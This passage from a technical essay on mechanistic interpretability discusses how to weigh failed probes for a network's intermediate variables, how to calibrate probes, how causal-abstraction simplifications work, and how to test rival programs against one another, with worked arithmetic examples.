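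Belief in the program is a separate quantity, because a network can hold a variable without running the program. Suppose that the program requires the variable and starts with a probability of 0.3. It then accounts for 60% of the initial belief that the variable is present. If the probe's result depends only on whether the variable is present, this proportion stays the same:

| | Detects 90% | Detects 50% |
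|---|---|---|
| Variable present, after a failure | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Variable present, after a success | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Program correct, after a failure | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Program correct, after a success | 0.45 | 0.38 |

With the better probe, a failure divides the program's probability by four, but a success raises it only by half. Either result from the weaker probe barely changes that probability.

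Repeating a weak test doesn't necessarily help. If ten probes with a 50% detection rate failed independently, belief in the variable would fall to about 0.03. But linear probes at ten different layers could all fail because the network uses the same non-linear code throughout, in which case ten failures provide little more evidence than one.

### Calibrating the probe on known networks

To estimate $d$, a researcher can run the probe on networks known to hold the variable. Lindner and colleagues' compiled transformers and Belay's engineered networks are possible sources. If the probe finds the variable in 18 of 20 such networks, the estimate is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.99. Given the prior and $f$ from the example, the belief after a failure could lie between 0.02 and 0.31, so a handful of known networks is too few to make a failed probe decisive.

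The known networks also have to resemble the network under study. Compiled transformers are unusually easy to probe because they keep their variables separate, so a detection rate measured on Lindner and colleagues' sorting network would overestimate the rate for its compressed version. A better set would include networks of similar size that encode the same variable in different ways, and the researcher would train the probe on the same amount of data for each network.

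The pass mark $f$ needs its own calibration, and untrained networks offer a rough guide. For the base-digit task, Darade and Thorat found that probes could already read the quotient accurately from untrained networks. With a pass mark of 0.9, such a probe would pass on both trained and untrained networks, so a pass would not show what the network had learned. The researcher would have to set the pass mark above the untrained score.

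The same idea is already in use for other methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model trained to have a known circuit, the set of connections between components that performs the task. It scores circuit-finding methods by how well they rank the true connections above the rest. These scores measure the recovery of connections, so they don't provide a detection rate for probes.

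Another part of the benchmark compares methods for locating a program's variables in pretrained models. A supervised search for aligned directions performed best. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, did no better than individual units. A researcher who looks for a variable only among sparse autoencoder features could therefore miss one that the supervised search would find.

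### What remains of the program when a variable is absent

Suppose that calibrated probes and patches have made it very likely that a variable is absent. The program may still describe the network once the researcher removes some of its detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define three operations for simplifying a model of causes and effects:

- *Marginalization* removes a variable and links the variables that determined it directly to those that depended on it.
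- *Variable merge* combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of their separate values.
- *Value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same value.

They illustrate the operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units compute the first number minus the second, the second minus the first, and the sum of the two, replacing any negative result with 0. The output is half the total of the three units. For 7 and 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Marginalization removes the third unit. Variable merge combines the other two into the pair (3, 0), and value merge keeps only the fact that the first number is larger. The remaining program checks which number is larger and returns it.

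Geiger and colleagues prove that these three operations are enough to build any alignment of this kind between a detailed model and a simpler one. A researcher can also apply them to a candidate program. Roughly, marginalization handles a network that skips a variable, variable merge handles one that fuses steps, and value merge handles one that coarsens a variable. Recoding requires none of the three, because changing coordinates leaves the program unchanged. Geiger and colleagues treat it separately, as a translation that loses no information, such as rotating the axes along which a network stores two bits.

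A program with three steps shows what each operation leaves for a researcher to test. The inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are digits from 0 to 9:

$$u = a + b, \qquad v = u \times c, \qquad y = v \bmod 10$$

For the inputs 7, 5 and 4, the program computes $u = 12$ and $v = 48$, and the answer is 8.

| Version of the program | Values for 7, 5, 4 | Example of a remaining test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12, 48, answer 8 | Replace 12 with 13: the answer becomes 2 |
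| $u$ marginalized | 48, answer 8 | Replace 48 with 49: the answer becomes 9 |
| $u$ and $v$ merged | (12, 48), answer 8 | Replace the pair with (13, 39): the answer becomes 9 |
| Only the last digits of $u$ and $v$ | 2, 8, answer 8 | Replace 2 with 3: the answer becomes 2 |
| $u$ and $v$ both marginalized | answer 8 | Change an input |

The program without $u$ still requires the network to compute $v$, but it doesn't specify how. A network could add 7 and 5 and multiply the sum by 4 in one operation, which fuses the first two steps. It could instead multiply 7 by 4 and 5 by 4 and add the products, which skips the sum $u$. Both networks fit the shortened program, so a successful fit doesn't show whether a network fuses the steps or skips $u$.

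Variable merge keeps $u$ but drops the claim that the network holds it separately from $v$. The researcher can replace the pair as a whole but can't predict the effect of changing $u$ alone. If $u$ can't be recovered from the pair's location at all, a further value merge discards it, which gives the same result as marginalizing $u$.

The last-digit version no longer requires the network to distinguish a sum of 12 from a sum of 2. It works because the last digit of $u$ determines the last digit of $v$. Keeping only whether $u$ is even would not work, since an even sum multiplied by 4 could end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A merge must preserve every distinction that later steps need. Geiger and colleagues give a simple case in which a merge breaks this rule and the simplified model is no longer a correct abstraction.

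With both intermediate variables gone, only the function from inputs to answers is left:

$$y = (a+b)c \bmod 10$$

Every correct program for the task computes this function, including the one that multiplies first. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy if the replacement values always come from the same input as the original ones.

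A network that implements the complete program also implements every valid simplification of it. A failed test of the version with last digits therefore counts against the complete program too, but a successful test of that version doesn't overturn evidence against the complete program.

### Three views of what an absence refutes

On one view, a missing variable refutes the program as a mechanism, because proposing a mechanism means claiming more than that it gives the right answers. For Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour, rather than just redescribing the behaviour. They also discuss interventionism, on which $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some change to $X$ would change $Y while everything else stayed fixed. If the network has no $u$, there is nothing to change, so the claim that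 $u$ causes the answer is false. Attributing the wrong program to a model can also lead to wrong predictions. A researcher who thought CodeLlama-13B kept a table of boxes would expect it to list an object that the text removes and later puts back, but the model often omits the object because of its tag for removed objects. Treating a missing variable as a refutation also prevents a defender from simplifying the program after every failure until only its correct answers remain.

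The second view is that the absence refutes the program only at the chosen level of detail. Scientists routinely explain one system at several levels, and an account of memory in terms of connections between neurons can leave out the chemistry of each connection without being false. A coarser account can also be the better one. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that learns to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, if a network needs only the last digit of $u$, a program that mentions the whole sum includes detail that doesn't affect the answer, so replacing the sum with its last digit improves the explanation.

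This defence works well for fusing and coarsening, where the simplified program can keep some intermediate variables and make new predictions about them. It works badly for a network that finds parity by counting, because removing the steps the network skips leaves only the state-bit program's input-output function.

A third view holds that a failed probe implies nothing about the program until the researcher has run causal tests and compared the program with a rival. A probe always tests several assumptions together: that the program is right, that the researcher has looked in the right place, and that the probe can read the network's encoding. Whether a variable can be decoded also does not reliably indicate whether the network uses it, as the base-digit networks showed. Without a rival, the researcher cannot judge whether the program's failures are unusual. Every simple program might describe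 the network imperfectly, and this one might still be the best available.

The third view is too strict as a general rule. When a calibrated probe fails, the probability that the variable is present can fall from 0.5 to 0.125 even without a rival, and counting layers can rule out a step-by-step program before anyone trains a probe. But the view is right about an isolated failure with an uncalibrated probe, because the variable may still be present. Once its absence is well established, the verdict on the program should depend on why it is absent. If the network skips the variable, the program is wrong as a mechanism for that part of the computation. If the network fuses steps or coarsens a variable, only the finer version of the program is wrong.

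### Several programs that fit one network

A program needs to be compared with a rival even after it has passed causal tests, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR is a form of parity, and several programs compute it. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 and, separately, whether only the second bit is 1.

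In one network with two hidden layers of three units each, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs by assigning their intermediate variables to groups of units. For both programs, they found assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total. They also first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then interpreted the units in each part as logic gates. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations.

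These totals exaggerate the number of rival programs, because Méloux and colleagues count a program found in two different places as two explanations. The 159 assignments involve only two programs. But even two are enough to show that a perfect causal score doesn't identify a unique program.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from programs, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started from parts of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation when the search started from programs. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because each function then had fewer spare units.

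These networks aren't transformers, and their inputs have only two bits, so two programs could disagree in fewer situations than they could on a richer task. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but argue that someone would have to show why. In their experiments, preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so. But a researcher who rejects one program because another passes its tests needs a unique explanation, or at least a test that only one of the two programs can pass.

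### An ordered test of a rival program

The three-step program and its rival that multiplies first can illustrate such a test. The three-step program adds 7 and 5, then multiplies the sum by 4. The rival computes the products 28 and 20, then adds them. Both reach 48 and then the answer 8.

1. **Write down where each program would hold its values.** In one possible layout, the add-first program computes the sum at the position of the second number, and the final position reads it from there. In the multiply-first program, the final position reads the two numbers separately, each from its own position. Discard any layout that needs more layers than the network has.

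2. **Find patches for which the programs give different answers, and record the predictions.** Run the network on 7, 5, 4, but replace what the final position reads from the second number's position with values from another input, the donor:

   | Donor | Add first | Multiply first |
   |---|---|---|
   | 6, 6, 4 | 12 × 4 = 48, answer 8 | 28 + 24 = 52, answer 2 |
   | 6, 5, 4 | 11 × 4 = 44, answer 4 | 28 + 20 = 48, answer 8 |

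Under each program, one donor should change the answer and the other should leave it unchanged, so a patch that only damages the network is unlikely to match the pattern for either program.

3. **Calibrate the probes for both programs.** Estimate how often they find the sum and the two products in networks that hold them, and how often they succeed in untrained networks. A probe that detects sums well may detect products badly.

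4. **Probe for the rival's variables as thoroughly as for the original ones.** Use the same type of probe, the same amount of data and the same range of layers and positions. If the probe finds the products but not the sum, that favours the rival only to the extent that calibration allows, since either could be a by-product.

5. **Run the patches on new inputs.** Include numbers that played no part in choosing the layers and positions. If the answers match the add-first column, the second number's position passes on information about both numbers. That still isn't proof of a sum, because a network that copied both numbers to that position would respond in the same way. To test for the sum itself, patch only the direction from which the probe reads it and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

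6. **Compare the network's mistakes with those each program would make.** When $c$ is 4, a wrong sum still leads to a multiple of 4, so the add-first program gives an even answer unless a later step also fails. A mistake in one of the two products can make the answer odd. Frequent odd answers would therefore favour the rival. Li and colleagues used errors in a similar way when they compared the lengths at which their networks lost track of parity and of the whole state.

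7. **If both programs fail, simplify them one operation at a time.** Derive new predictions for each simplified version and test them on inputs that the earlier tests didn't use. Stop while at least one intermediate variable remains, because after that the two programs are the same.
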